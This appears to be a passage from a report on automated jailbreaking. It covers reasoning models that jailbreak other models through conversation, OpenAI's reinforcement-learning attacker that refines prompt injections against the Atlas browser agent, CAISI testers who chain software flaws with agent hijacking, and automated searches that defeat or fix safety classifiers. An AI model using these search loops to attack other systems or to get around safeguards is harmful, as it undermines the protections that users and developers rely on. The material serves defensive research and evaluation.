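*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a shift from writing jailbreaks by hand to searching for them automatically, for example by having one model refine its prompts against another. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated to cover work from 2026, reports a study by Hagendorff and colleagues in which four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tried to jailbreak other models through conversation. The overall success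 rate was 97.14%. More capable reasoning models were better at jailbreaking, so each advance could also produce a better attacker. In other research, attack models with only about a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, jailbroke much larger ones.

An overall success rate can obscure large differences between models, as FAR.AI's results for the strongest and weakest ones show. But jailbreaking was once limited to patient enthusiasts with the necessary skill, and attackers can increasingly download tools that replace that skill.

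Developers have begun to use the same method. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to invent prompt injections against the browser agent in Atlas, rewarding the attempts that succeeded. The attack model sends an injection to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attack model then uses this output to revise the injection and try again. OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so it describes its access to that reasoning as an "asymmetric advantage" over outside attackers.

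The search found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks and released the retrained version to all Atlas users. OpenAI has not shown that real attackers now succeed less often, and describes the results only as "early promise".

OpenAI reports that government testers at CAISI similarly used ChatGPT Agent to help them attack the product itself. The testers found software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time.

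The 2026 evidence does not yet show that automated search clearly favors either attackers or developers. AISI's automated search defeated Anthropic's classifiers, while OpenAI used its own to find and fix a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers of a hosted model should gain more from automation than attackers if they use it, because they can search before attackers have access, see why each attack failed and retrain on what they find. If the model is open-weight, attackers can search with the same access to its internals, and later fixes don't reach the copies they already have.
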